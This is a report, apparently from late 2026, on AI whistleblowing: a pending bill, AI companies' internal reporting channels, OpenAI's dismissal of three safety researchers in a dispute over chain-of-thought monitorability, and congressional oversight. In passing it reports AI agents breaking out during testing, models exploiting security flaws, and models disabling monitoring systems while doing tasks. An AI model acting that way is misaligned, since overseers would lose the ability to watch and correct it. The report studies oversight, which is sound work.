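No AI company appears to have publicly opposed S. 1792, and no employment lawyer appears to have published a detailed critique of it. Fisher Phillips advises employers to prepare for the bill by adding AI risks to their internal reporting systems and training managers to handle reports. Companies may have objected privately, or may have seen no need to argue against a stalled bill.

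Critics have some grounds to object to the text, because its scope is very wide for a bill about AI. A restaurant that used AI software to schedule shifts and then underpaid its staff might be violating federal law in a way "related to" the use of AI, although wage laws already deal with underpayment. The bill excludes common products that contain AI, such as word processors, but it still covers a great deal of business software. Congress could limit the danger clause to advanced models without losing much of what the frontier employees asked for.

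Employers could also complain that they don't know what an "appropriate" response to a danger is. Gitau and colleagues think the phrase favors companies, but it would also leave careful companies unsure what the law requires, which is another reason to delete it.

Confidentiality is probably the most serious concern. A worker could give sensitive details about a frontier model to any of the 535 voting members of Congress, and the bill doesn't require the recipient to keep them secret. Joshua Achiam objected to the Right to Warn letter because employees would decide for themselves when to reveal secrets. That objection still applies here, but less strongly, because the bill doesn't protect disclosures to the press. Congress could reduce the risk by naming a secure office to receive technical material, while still letting employees tell any member that a problem exists.

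## How well do AI companies' own reporting channels work?

The better channels give staff a clear way to report a danger, but there is little evidence that the reports change what companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic have published policies that cover AI safety and let staff report anonymously. No leading AI company publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them. In the best-documented case, OpenAI executives reportedly dismissed a warning about testing, months before the Hugging Face attack.

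### What the policies promise

The scores in this table come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

| Company | Is the policy public? | Who can report | Anonymous reports | Who handles safety reports | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only the part about its safety policy | Employees and directors, and apparently outside evaluators | Yes | Responsible Scaling Officer | 5.7 |
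| Google DeepMind | No, only Google's code of conduct | Employees and the extended workforce | Unclear | Unclear | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Employees, contractors and others who work for it | Yes | Compliance team | 5.4 |
| Meta | No, only a summary in its code of conduct | All Meta personnel | Planned for AI safety reports | Planned: a governance team and two senior managers | 4.7 |
| xAI | No | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | 1.0 |

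OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) is the most detailed public document on these channels. It separates misconduct, which mostly means breaking a law or a company rule, from "AI safety concerns", which are any good-faith worries that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. The policy is much broader than SB 53 because a concern doesn't have to involve 50 predicted casualties or come from someone on a safety team.

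OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from other reports, and aims to acknowledge them within two business days. An investigator then gathers documents, interviews people and tries to decide whether anyone broke a rule. The person who made the report should get an update within 30 days, and the board's Audit Committee may hear about serious allegations.

A safety concern gets a review, which the policy distinguishes from a formal investigation. The Compliance team and relevant experts check whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. If so, they can close the matter without anyone deciding whether the employee was right. Otherwise, they can take it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy sets no deadline for the review, and the company promises only to tell the employee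 when it is over.

OpenAI reasons that safety questions need a lot of context and that people can disagree about them in good faith. That is fair, since a compliance officer is badly placed to overrule researchers on a technical question. But the review offers little to an employee who complains that the decision makers themselves are being reckless. Such an employee would do better to look for a broken rule, because OpenAI treats an intentional breach of its safety policies as misconduct and investigates it fully.

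Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. Its broader whistleblowing policy is internal. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit run by Karl Koch, therefore lists only OpenAI's policy as public in *AI Companies*, while the Future of Life Institute also counts Anthropic's. AIWI notes that Anthropic takes anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, staff can also use an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety suggestions.

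Meta told the Future of Life Institute that it was still developing a procedure for reports about catastrophic dangers and breaches of its safety framework. Every report would ultimately go to an internal governance team, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, so a complaint that the Chief AI Officer was rushing a model would reach that officer. The institute found that OpenAI and Google each had a separate channel for complaints about senior executives, but it found none at Anthropic, Meta or xAI.

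Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all forbid retaliation in some detail. OpenAI may also check on people for signs of retaliation 30 to 45 days after certain investigations close. But these promises may not be enforceable. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) points out that an internal policy doesn't normally override an American employer's right to dismiss staff at will. An employee who suffers retaliation would still have to rely mainly on the law.

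### How much the scores can tell us

The Future of Life Institute rated each company against 29 criteria. Most came from international standards for whistleblowing systems and the EU's Whistleblower Directive, and the Institute added others specific to AI, such as protection for staff who report that their employer has misled outside evaluators. A company could earn up to 10 points on each criterion and got none where information was missing. Its overall score is the average of its scores in five categories.

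Only 0.3 points separate the top three companies, which is too little to rank them. At least one rating, OpenAI's zero for anonymous two-way reporting, also looks wrong. OpenAI promises in its policy that Compliance and an anonymous employee can communicate with each other through its reporting hotline, the Integrity Line. Full marks on that criterion would raise OpenAI's score to about 5.6.

Google's score is harder to trust because it rests largely on the company's own answers to a survey. OpenAI's answers show that a company can describe its protections more generously than its written policy supports. Asked whether it protects staff who go to outsiders, such as regulators or accredited journalists, when internal channels fail, OpenAI chose the most generous option, "broadly protected", with a note that mentioned only government agencies. Its policy lists media leaks as misconduct and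 mentions protection for public disclosures only in an appendix for the EU. Outsiders can't check Google's answers against a written policy in this way.

The low scores are probably more informative. All nine companies in the index, including four not in the table, received zero for measuring how well their reporting systems work and for having an outside body certify them. Trade secrecy does not explain these scores. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics about their whistleblowing cases.

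A company can also have a good policy and still treat its critics badly. The index's panel of seven experts thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies. The evidence is strongest for Meta, which obtained an emergency arbitration ruling against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook. The ruling forbids her from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. Meta relied on a non-disparagement agreement she signed when she left.

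The cases against Google are weaker. A DeepMind engineer claims the company dismissed him for protesting against its military work. Google disputes this. A British tribunal rejected a sales employee's claim that Google had punished her for whistleblowing. The institute knew of no public retaliation complaint at Anthropic, which is mildly reassuring, though employees may have stayed silent.

### Do employees know about the channels and trust them?

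The main evidence is an anonymous survey that AIWI ran in 2025, which Koch described in *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. Among respondents whose companies claimed to have a whistleblowing policy, 55% did not know that it existed or could not find it. The vast majority had received no training on it, and more than 90% could not name an organisation that supports whistleblowers. About half had little confidence that they could judge whether something they saw was a serious risk.

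Koch gave no sample size. AIWI first sent the survey to people in its own network and later opened it to the public, so the respondents were probably more interested in whistleblowing than their colleagues. That could have made them more distrustful, but it should also have made them more likely to know about the policies, so the true share of staff who don't know about them may be higher than 55%.

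One respondent, quoted in AIWI's campaign material, expected to face "subtle, indirect consequences" for making an official report, rather than be fired. Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. A former insider told AIWI that managers automatically learned when someone took part in training on internal whistleblowing. If so, even people who only wanted to learn how the system worked had reason to avoid the training.

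These findings are more than a year old and predate OpenAI's current policy. AIWI has since started a larger effort with Coventry University, open to staff at six companies, but we have found no results from it.

OpenAI's policy has improved since the survey. AIWI and a group of experts reviewed the three-page 2024 version and sent the company 13 recommendations. AIWI judged that the 13-page version of January 2026 at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. The largest change was to give Compliance the central role. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* noted that reports under the old policy went through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. OpenAI says it began the revision before it received the recommendations.

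OpenAI's policy still doesn't mention any way to appeal the outcome or take a rejected concern directly to the board's safety committee. It also leaves out the monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires. OpenAI may provide some of these in practice, and it told the Future of Life Institute that staff can report to a board member or committee. AIWI advises anyone with a serious concern to see an independent lawyer before reporting it internally. AIWI helps insiders find such lawyers, so it is not neutral on this, but the advice is sensible because much depends on how a report is worded and who receives it.

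### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The two OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring of tests emailed top executives, the most direct internal route. The tests were meant to measure how advanced the newest models were. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly, and the employees say OpenAI added no security measures in response.

Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman reported this in The New York Times on 29 September 2026, in the story DT Next reprinted. The reporters saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns, so there is little doubt that the warning existed. The claim that nothing changed afterwards rests on the employees' word. The exact date of the emails and the names of the executives who received them are not public. Employees told the paper that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security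 officer, made many of the daily security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not closely involved.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company took such concerns seriously and had slowed some AI development, but recognised "a need to move faster" on security.

Some outside researchers found flaws that exposed OpenAI employees' internal communications and could have exposed computer code and users' chats. The researchers said OpenAI initially disregarded their reports, but Pusateri said the company took immediate action.

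The earlier signs in OpenAI's own account of the attack give the two employees some support. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the missed signs included models exploiting security flaws. These signs were technical and separate from the employees' emails, but they point to the same weakness.

Before the attack, OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had a monitoring system that covered all "standard internal coding agent deployments" and read the agents' written reasoning. This and the employees' account could both be true, because the employees were worried about models during testing, and a test of hacking ability may not count as a standard deployment. If so, the employees had found a gap in a system that otherwise looked thorough.

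The critic Gary Marcus wrote in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (2026) that the story was reason enough to replace OpenAI's management. OpenAI has accepted that acting on earlier signals could have prevented the attack, so closer monitoring had a good chance of helping, though the emails don't prove that it would have stopped the attack.

The formal channel might not have worked better than an email. Nobody has reported whether the employees tried it. If they had, Compliance would have asked whether the right people had made the decision with enough information. The executives presumably had the authority to decide how to run the tests, and they knew about the risk from the emails, so Compliance could have closed the matter without breaking the policy. It could also have bypassed the executives and gone to the board's safety committee, but that would have taken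 courage with a launch approaching.

The employees eventually went to the press. AIWI found the same move from internal to outside reporting in most of its own case studies.

### Outside assessors as another route

Third-party assessors, outside organisations that a company lets examine its models or safety practices, could give employees another place to raise concerns. They may understand a technical concern better than a regulator would, and they don't report to the executives who set the launch date.

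Until recently, outside testers were in a weak position. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, was one of those who tested GPT-4 before its release. He thought the testing project was too small and the model's safety measures were ineffective. By his account, he took these concerns to OpenAI's board and lost his place in the project as a result.

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that by mid-2026 it was working with several outside groups, but that their findings from before a model's release were still confidential unless it approved publication. METR published some of its work after such a review and said that OpenAI's redactions had not changed its conclusions. OpenAI also acknowledged that outside testing had finished only after staff were already using the model widely. Assessors who finish that late can't do much about dangers during internal testing,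 which was when the Hugging Face attack happened.

Both leading companies changed their arrangements after the attack. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff now had access similar to an employee's. It compared them to bank examiners, the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

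In November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask to delay publication. A delay could matter more than a redaction if it lasted until after the model's release, when a warning would be less useful.

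The comparison with bank examiners is generous to Anthropic, because examiners have legal powers and a bank can't make them leave, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Koch made a similar point in 2025 when he noted that OpenAI could refuse evaluators access in future. An assessor that depends on a company's goodwill has some reason to be tactful, even if nobody edits its conclusions.

The rules on what employees may tell the assessors are less clear. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic full marks for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies and regulators, and gave OpenAI zero. That score is harsh, because OpenAI's policy protects reports to government bodies, including reports of potentially catastrophic dangers to California's Attorney General. But METR and Apollo are not government bodies, and the policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties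 as misconduct.

An OpenAI employee is presumably authorised to answer an assessor's questions within the agreed scope, but may not be authorised to volunteer information about a different project. The whistleblower laws that cover reports to officials would probably not protect an employee who did so. The risk is real at OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers that autumn in a dispute over their contact with outsiders. Both companies could reduce it by stating in writing that staff may raise any safety concern with an embedded assessor, in confidence and without asking a manager first.

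## Retaliation or discipline for a leak? The disputed dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around 1 October 2026. The three believe the company punished them for raising safety concerns and working with outside experts. OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information, but it has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Even if the researchers' account is true, they would have a difficult whistleblower case, because the law probably doesn't protect most of what they are known to have done.

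### Their work and objections in summer 2026

Much of the dispute concerns the chain of thought, the notes an AI model writes as it works through a problem. OpenAI released its first "reasoning model", which writes such notes before it answers, in late 2024. People can read the notes to see part of how the model reached a decision and to catch misbehaviour. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that companies should preserve this ability, which researchers call monitorability. Wang was a co-author, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal story from late October.

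A model's chain of thought is less useful if the model does more of its thinking before writing anything down. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* explains that OpenAI recently changed its models' design to let them think longer before producing each token (a word or part of a word) of the chain of thought. This seems to make the models more capable, but it may leave people with less of their reasoning to read.

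That summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it.

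Korbak was working on the Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI had agreed to let METR examine the attack, but people inside the company disagreed about how much METR should see. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups away from OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would get too little access. OpenAI settled on a limited inquiry and made Korbak its main technical contact.

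METR then hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help analyse the agents' logs. Korbak exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Balesni and Korbak therefore both had work-related reasons to talk to the same outsider.

Wang was mainly worried about the speed of AI development. KJZZ reported that she signed the July letter from AI company employees and coined its term "pacing", which means slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety research can catch up.

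All three had publicly criticised the industry or OpenAI. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a post in which Balesni put the chance that AI will kill everyone at more than 10%, and another in which Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" but very happy to be allowed to say so. Posts like these could help either side, because they show that OpenAI could easily have known the researchers' views, but also that it had tolerated their blunt criticism.

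### From a press report to the dismissals

On 1 September, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused" in a post on X, and said he was concerned about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor.

The design soon became a political issue. On 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sent OpenAI a set of questions (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). Among other things, he asked what the company had done to assess whether changes to Astra, including "opaque recurrence", would affect oversight of its agents.

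Within weeks of the article, an OpenAI official announced internally that the company was investigating a leak. Its security team called in Balesni, Korbak, Wang and others, and asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators suspected Greenblatt was behind the leak and wanted to read what the researchers had written to him on Signal. The security officers saw that some of the researchers had set messages to delete automatically after a chosen time. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

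The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October. Other evidence shows only that they took place between Monday 28 September and Thursday 1 October. News of them was out by that Thursday, and the following week both sides wrote that they had taken place "last week". OpenAI would have asked to see the researchers' phones about a week before the dismissals, in late September.

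The researchers published an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees on Thursday 8 October. They urged the company to keep working with outside safety groups, keep its models monitorable, and protect open discussion between its safety staff and outsiders. OpenAI must have had the letter by Wednesday, because an unnamed research leader responded to its recommendations in an internal memo that day. The company replied publicly on the morning of Friday 9 October, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

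### The two accounts

The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason. Korbak says the company told him verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, without saying what he had done or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced. OpenAI told Balesni that he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking.

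Wang says the only reason OpenAI gave for dismissing her was that she had accessed an executive's email. In her account, reported by Financial Express, OpenAI had given her access to the inbox for recruiting, and the IT department didn't remove that access when she asked. She says the inbox was mixed in with her own on her phone, and that she opened a sensitive email by mistake in September and told the executive at once.

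OpenAI's public explanation is much less detailed. On 9 October, it said its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their letter. It also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes the company as finding a "pattern of misconduct".

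| Question | The researchers | OpenAI | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They had raised safety concerns and worked with outsiders | They broke policies on sensitive information | Disputed |
| Did they share secrets outside the company? | No, never | They mishandled sensitive information | Disputed; OpenAI has not disclosed what the information was |
| Was it wrong to use Signal? | Disappearing messages are normal security practice | Signal wasn't an approved channel, but it wasn't the only reason | Korbak agrees that he used it; its importance is disputed |
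| What did Wang do wrong? | She opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | The access itself wasn't a problem | OpenAI has not disclosed what was |
| Did OpenAI explain itself in writing? | They received no written explanation of what they had mishandled | It generally keeps employment matters private | No explanation is public |
| Should models stay monitorable? | Yes | Yes | Agreed |

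The reply about Wang is puzzling because OpenAI first said that the three had violated policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information, but a spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with Wang's access itself. OpenAI may have meant that Wang was allowed to have the access but misused it, though it has never said how.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have publicly accused any of the three of giving secrets to The Information. Its investigators seem to have suspected that the researchers passed information to Greenblatt, who then passed it to the press. Greenblatt denies leaking any confidential information to The Information, and told the Journal that he never shares such information with reporters. METR has since hired him, and presumably believes him, since it depends on AI companies to trust it with their secrets.

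His denial covers only what reached reporters. Korbak or Balesni could have told him something that OpenAI wanted to keep internal, even if he told no one else. But many other people could have been the article's source. Two dozen OpenAI employees belonged to the Slack channel where Balesni had posted Greenblatt's proposal, and AI company staff had been discussing less readable designs all summer.

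The use of disappearing messages is weak evidence, because someone who discusses a hacking investigation has a good reason not to keep a permanent record on a personal phone. But the disappearing-message setting may also have destroyed the best evidence of what the researchers told Greenblatt. Neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use deleted messages to show whether the researchers shared a secret.

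Understanding AI points out that a company that had fired people for raising safety concerns would have strong reasons not to admit it. People who had leaked would have equally strong reasons to deny it. According to thezvi, outside commentators mostly sided with the researchers because of OpenAI's track record. The 2024 exit contracts are a good reason to be cautious about the company's denials, but they are not evidence of what happened in September 2026.

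Balesni himself has offered a more innocent explanation, saying that part of him hopes it was "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep" after a difficult summer. This seems at least as plausible as the other two explanations. OpenAI was under intense pressure, it wanted to find a leaker, and it discovered that its staff had been sending disappearing messages to the man it suspected. Managers could have lost trust in them without having proof of a leak or wanting to punish them for their views.

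### Would whistleblower law protect them?

OpenAI is private and based in San Francisco, so the researchers would probably have to rely on California law. Dismissal clearly counts as harm. They would have more trouble showing that they made a protected disclosure to someone the law lists, and that the disclosure contributed to OpenAI's decision to dismiss them.

| What they did | Who received it | Is it likely to be protected? |
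|---|---|---|
| Balesni's proposal against less readable designs | Colleagues, a senior executive, a board member | Only if he had good reason to think the designs were illegal or posed a catastrophic risk |
| Korbak's complaint that METR would get too little access | People inside OpenAI | Probably not, unless he connected it to a legal duty |
| Conversations with METR and Greenblatt | Outside researchers | No |
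| Posts on X and the July letter | The public | Probably not |
| The October open letter | OpenAI's board and safety committees, then the public | It came after the dismissals, so it can't have caused them |

Balesni's proposal looks like the best candidate. But California's general whistleblower law requires a report that someone is breaking the law, and an argument that companies should agree to avoid a design is not, on its face, such a report. Balesni could try to connect his proposal to OpenAI's published safety framework, which SB 53 requires the company to follow. He would probably struggle to claim that OpenAI was hiding the problem, because, according to Blumenthal's questions, the company had already acknowledged that Astra would be harder to monitor.

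SB 53 might help Balesni more, because it lets safety staff report some dangers that break no law. He is very likely a covered employee, and a model escaping its developer's control is one of the dangers the law lists. He would still need reasonable grounds to believe that the danger was specific and large enough to meet the law's threshold, and a general fear about less readable models might not be enough. A senior executive with authority over him would count as a recipient for the report, but SB 53 doesn't mention board members. Balesni's proposal isn't public, so it may contain more specific warnings than the press accounts suggest.

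The law protects Korbak least. If OpenAI did dismiss him for how he communicated with METR, that was probably not illegal retaliation, because the law doesn't protect disclosures to METR. It could still have been very unfair, since OpenAI had assigned him to talk to METR. To win, he would have to show that the METR explanation was a pretext for punishing him for a different report that the law does protect, such as a warning to a manager that OpenAI was breaking its own safety rules.

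The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies when testing models. OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If one of the researchers had told a manager before the dismissals that testing fell short of OpenAI's promises, the lawsuit would support the claim that this belief was reasonable, but no such report has become public.

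Nothing public suggests that any of the three had gone to a regulator or legislator before OpenAI dismissed them. Constantin reported that twenty House Democrats later asked Sam Altman to protect OpenAI's whistleblowers. Their letter can't give legal protection to a disclosure made before it.

As of early December, no lawsuit, agency complaint or settlement involving the researchers has turned up. This is weak evidence about the strength of their case, because they still have plenty of time to sue, and an arbitration or private settlement might never become public.

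### Why timing doesn't settle it

OpenAI dismissed Balesni after he circulated his proposal, probably within 90 days. California law would therefore presume retaliation, but only if the proposal was a protected disclosure.

The sequence of events also fits either account. If OpenAI wanted to get rid of critics, it might have waited to use a leak investigation as an excuse. If it was really looking for a leaker, it would have started after the article of 1 September and questioned the people closest to Greenblatt, who were also some of its most outspoken safety staff. The researchers had kept their jobs despite objecting for months before the article appeared. This slightly favours OpenAI's account, though pressure on the company from METR's report and the public reaction was also growing in those weeks.

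Several kinds of document would tell outsiders much more:

1. **OpenAI's rules on outside contacts and messaging apps as they stood in August.** According to the researchers' letter, the company was developing its policies in real time during the Hugging Face investigation. Dismissal would be easier to justify if there was already a written ban on using Signal.
2. **Both versions of Balesni's proposal, and his authorisation to talk to Greenblatt.** Comparing the internal version with the one he sent would show whether he had really removed the secrets.
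3. **The investigators' report.** It should show what OpenAI thought had leaked, what evidence it found, and whether the "pattern of misconduct" amounted to more than Signal and one email.
4. **Records of how OpenAI treated other employees.** Its investigators questioned others besides these three. If some of them had also messaged outsiders on Signal but kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain the difference.
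5. **Executives' messages about the dismissals.** A complaint about the monitorability campaign in these messages would greatly strengthen the researchers' case.
6. **Wang's requests to the IT department and her message to the executive.** These would be easy to check, and could confirm or refute most of her account.

OpenAI holds nearly all of these documents. If the researchers sued in California and the company had to prove it would have dismissed them anyway, a general statement about trust would not be enough. Outside court, OpenAI has no duty to show the documents to anyone, and it may have good reasons to keep some of their contents private, such as the design details in Balesni's proposal.

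### Two earlier dismissals

Wang wrote on 8 October that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out "under suspicious circumstances". She didn't give names, but two earlier cases resemble theirs in some ways.

After an internal investigation, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted at the time that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on the superalignment team, which studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. He says the alleged leak was a harmless brainstorming document he had shared with three outside researchers.

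Aschenbrenner believes OpenAI really fired him over a memo warning that it was not protecting its model weights and technical secrets well enough against spies, especially Chinese ones. He shared the memo with the board after a major security incident. By his account, which thezvi summarised, human resources gave him an official warning for doing so, and OpenAI questioned him about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company before dismissing him. OpenAI has said that the concerns he raised did not lead to his dismissal. No similar complaint from Izmailov has turned up, though OpenAI fired him over the same alleged offence. This makes it a little more likely that OpenAI really was looking for a leaker.

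The other case didn't involve a leak. In February 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president in charge of its product policy team, in January. Beiermeister had opposed a planned "adult mode" that would allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT, and had told colleagues that its protections for children weren't good enough. According to the Journal, OpenAI told her the reason was sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called the accusation false. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at the company.

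In all three episodes, someone objected to how OpenAI handled a risk, the company gave an unrelated reason for the dismissal, and outsiders never saw the evidence. This is a reason to want an independent review, but it is weak evidence of a policy of retaliation. OpenAI employs many people who criticise its approach to safety, and some of them would lose their jobs for ordinary reasons even at a fair company. Dismissals that follow an objection also get far more press coverage than others. A better test would be whether OpenAI dismisses its internal critics more often than other staff who have broken the same rules, but nobody outside the company has the figures.

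### Secrecy and safety

OpenAI has strong reasons to keep its model designs secret. Stealing a model's weights means copying very large files, but someone can pass on the main idea behind a new design in a short conversation. A good idea can save a competitor months of research, and foreign governments want such secrets too. In his memo, Aschenbrenner complained that OpenAI did not protect these secrets well enough.

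Insiders pose a real threat. In October, police arrested a person accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, the Free Press Journal reported. The Chinese outlet Ifeng reported in November that the accused, an OpenAI engineer, had pleaded not guilty. The arrest has no known connection to the three researchers.

Anthropic makes a similar distinction. In October, it gave METR staff access much like an employee's and told its own employees to share information with METR. It excluded some categories that it said had a high risk of leaking, including model architectures. A company can therefore be fairly open with outside assessors and still refuse to discuss its designs.

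There is also a safety argument for keeping this design secret. If hiding more of a model's reasoning makes the model more capable, other companies may copy the technique as soon as they hear about it. Pachocki's concern about starting a race was reasonable, and anyone who leaked the design to prevent models with less readable reasoning might have led other companies to build them.

But complete secrecy would make it almost impossible to prevent such a race. OpenAI and the researchers both say that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry. Companies can't agree to avoid a type of design unless someone describes it to outsiders, at least in general terms. Balesni says he was doing this with permission and with the sensitive details removed. Outsiders also have good reasons to ask about the design's effects, since OpenAI disclosed in October two cases in which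 its models had disabled monitoring systems while carrying out tasks.

A partial solution is to let staff discuss how a design affects safety, but not how it works. For example, OpenAI could let them tell approved outsiders how much of a model's reasoning people can still read, without explaining the technique that changed this. A detailed description of the effects may give away the technique, but written rules would still be much better than expecting employees to guess. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how staff can talk to auditors, and says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns.

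Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to withdraw from METR. That hasn't happened. METR was one of the four assessors OpenAI signed agreements with in November. But the new terms limit conversations with staff. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, another of the assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to talk to other employees. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

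These rules are clearer than the ones Korbak describes from the summer, and they should help protect OpenAI's designs. They also bar employees who aren't on the approved list from talking confidentially with Apollo about a danger that managers have ignored.

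## How do lawmakers use insiders' reports?

Members of Congress mostly use insiders' reports to question companies in public, through letters with deadlines and sometimes hearings. A letter can't force a company to do anything, and OpenAI's record of answering is mixed. In 2024 it replied to five senators within nine days. In 2026 it answered a group of House Democrats a week late and didn't mention the warnings from two of its own employees. The Democrats asked for answers to their latest questions by 13 November, and none has turned up. On 3 January 2027 their party takes control of both chambers and gains the power to issue subpoenas.

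### What each tool can force a company to do

| Tool | Who can use it | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Public letter | Any member of Congress | Nothing |
| Hearing | The chair of a committee or subcommittee | Nothing, if the chair only invites it |
| Subpoena | A committee, often through its chair | Hand over documents or testify, or risk a contempt vote |
| Bill | Any member can introduce one, but it needs both chambers and normally the president's signature | Obey it, once it becomes law |

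The majority party in each chamber of Congress chairs its committees. Republicans have held both the House and the Senate throughout 2026, so a Democrat such as Greg Casar can write to OpenAI but can't make it answer. In August, Casar and other House Democrats asked the Speaker, Mike Johnson, for hearings with the heads of AI companies, according to Casar's office. The Next Web pointed out that only Johnson and the Republican chairs could schedule them.

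A chair can write a much more threatening letter. Senator Ron Johnson, the Wisconsin Republican who chairs the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, asked the former health official Anthony Fauci for an interview and wrote that he would "not hesitate to use compulsory process", such as a subpoena, if Fauci refused or delayed (Johnson, 2026).

Lawmakers can back a subpoena with the threat of contempt. In 2023 the chair of the House Judiciary Committee threatened Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with a contempt vote for failing to supply documents (Amiri, 2023, *House Republicans want to hold Mark Zuckerberg in contempt*). A contempt vote can lead to a criminal case, but the Justice Department decides whether to bring one. Congress can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena, but this is slow.

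The best example involving AI companies is a New York City Council hearing on 5 October 2026, where the speaker, Julie Menin, wanted companies and former employees to appear. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to come after Menin's office warned them that they could face subpoenas, according to *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to testify at NYC hearing on AI* (Cattan and Nahmias, 2026). Meta had already agreed. The council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit after it didn't respond, but SpaceX still didn't appear, according to *NYC Council hearing on AI risks* (The Indian Express).

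Lawmakers don't always get answers when companies testify. The companies sent policy and safety staff to the New York City Council hearing. When council members asked OpenAI's witness, Morgan Dwyer, about the three safety researchers the company had dismissed, Dwyer said she had not been involved and didn't know whether they were dismissed for sharing information (Dugan, *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails*). A subpoena for records of the decision would have been harder to deflect.

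Letters are still useful because members of Congress can send one within days, without anyone's permission, and reporters can compare the company's reply with information that comes out later. A letter may also prompt a company to keep evidence. Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, advises companies to preserve relevant emails and messages as soon as a congressional inquiry is reasonably foreseeable, even without a subpoena.

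### From the SEC complaint to three letters

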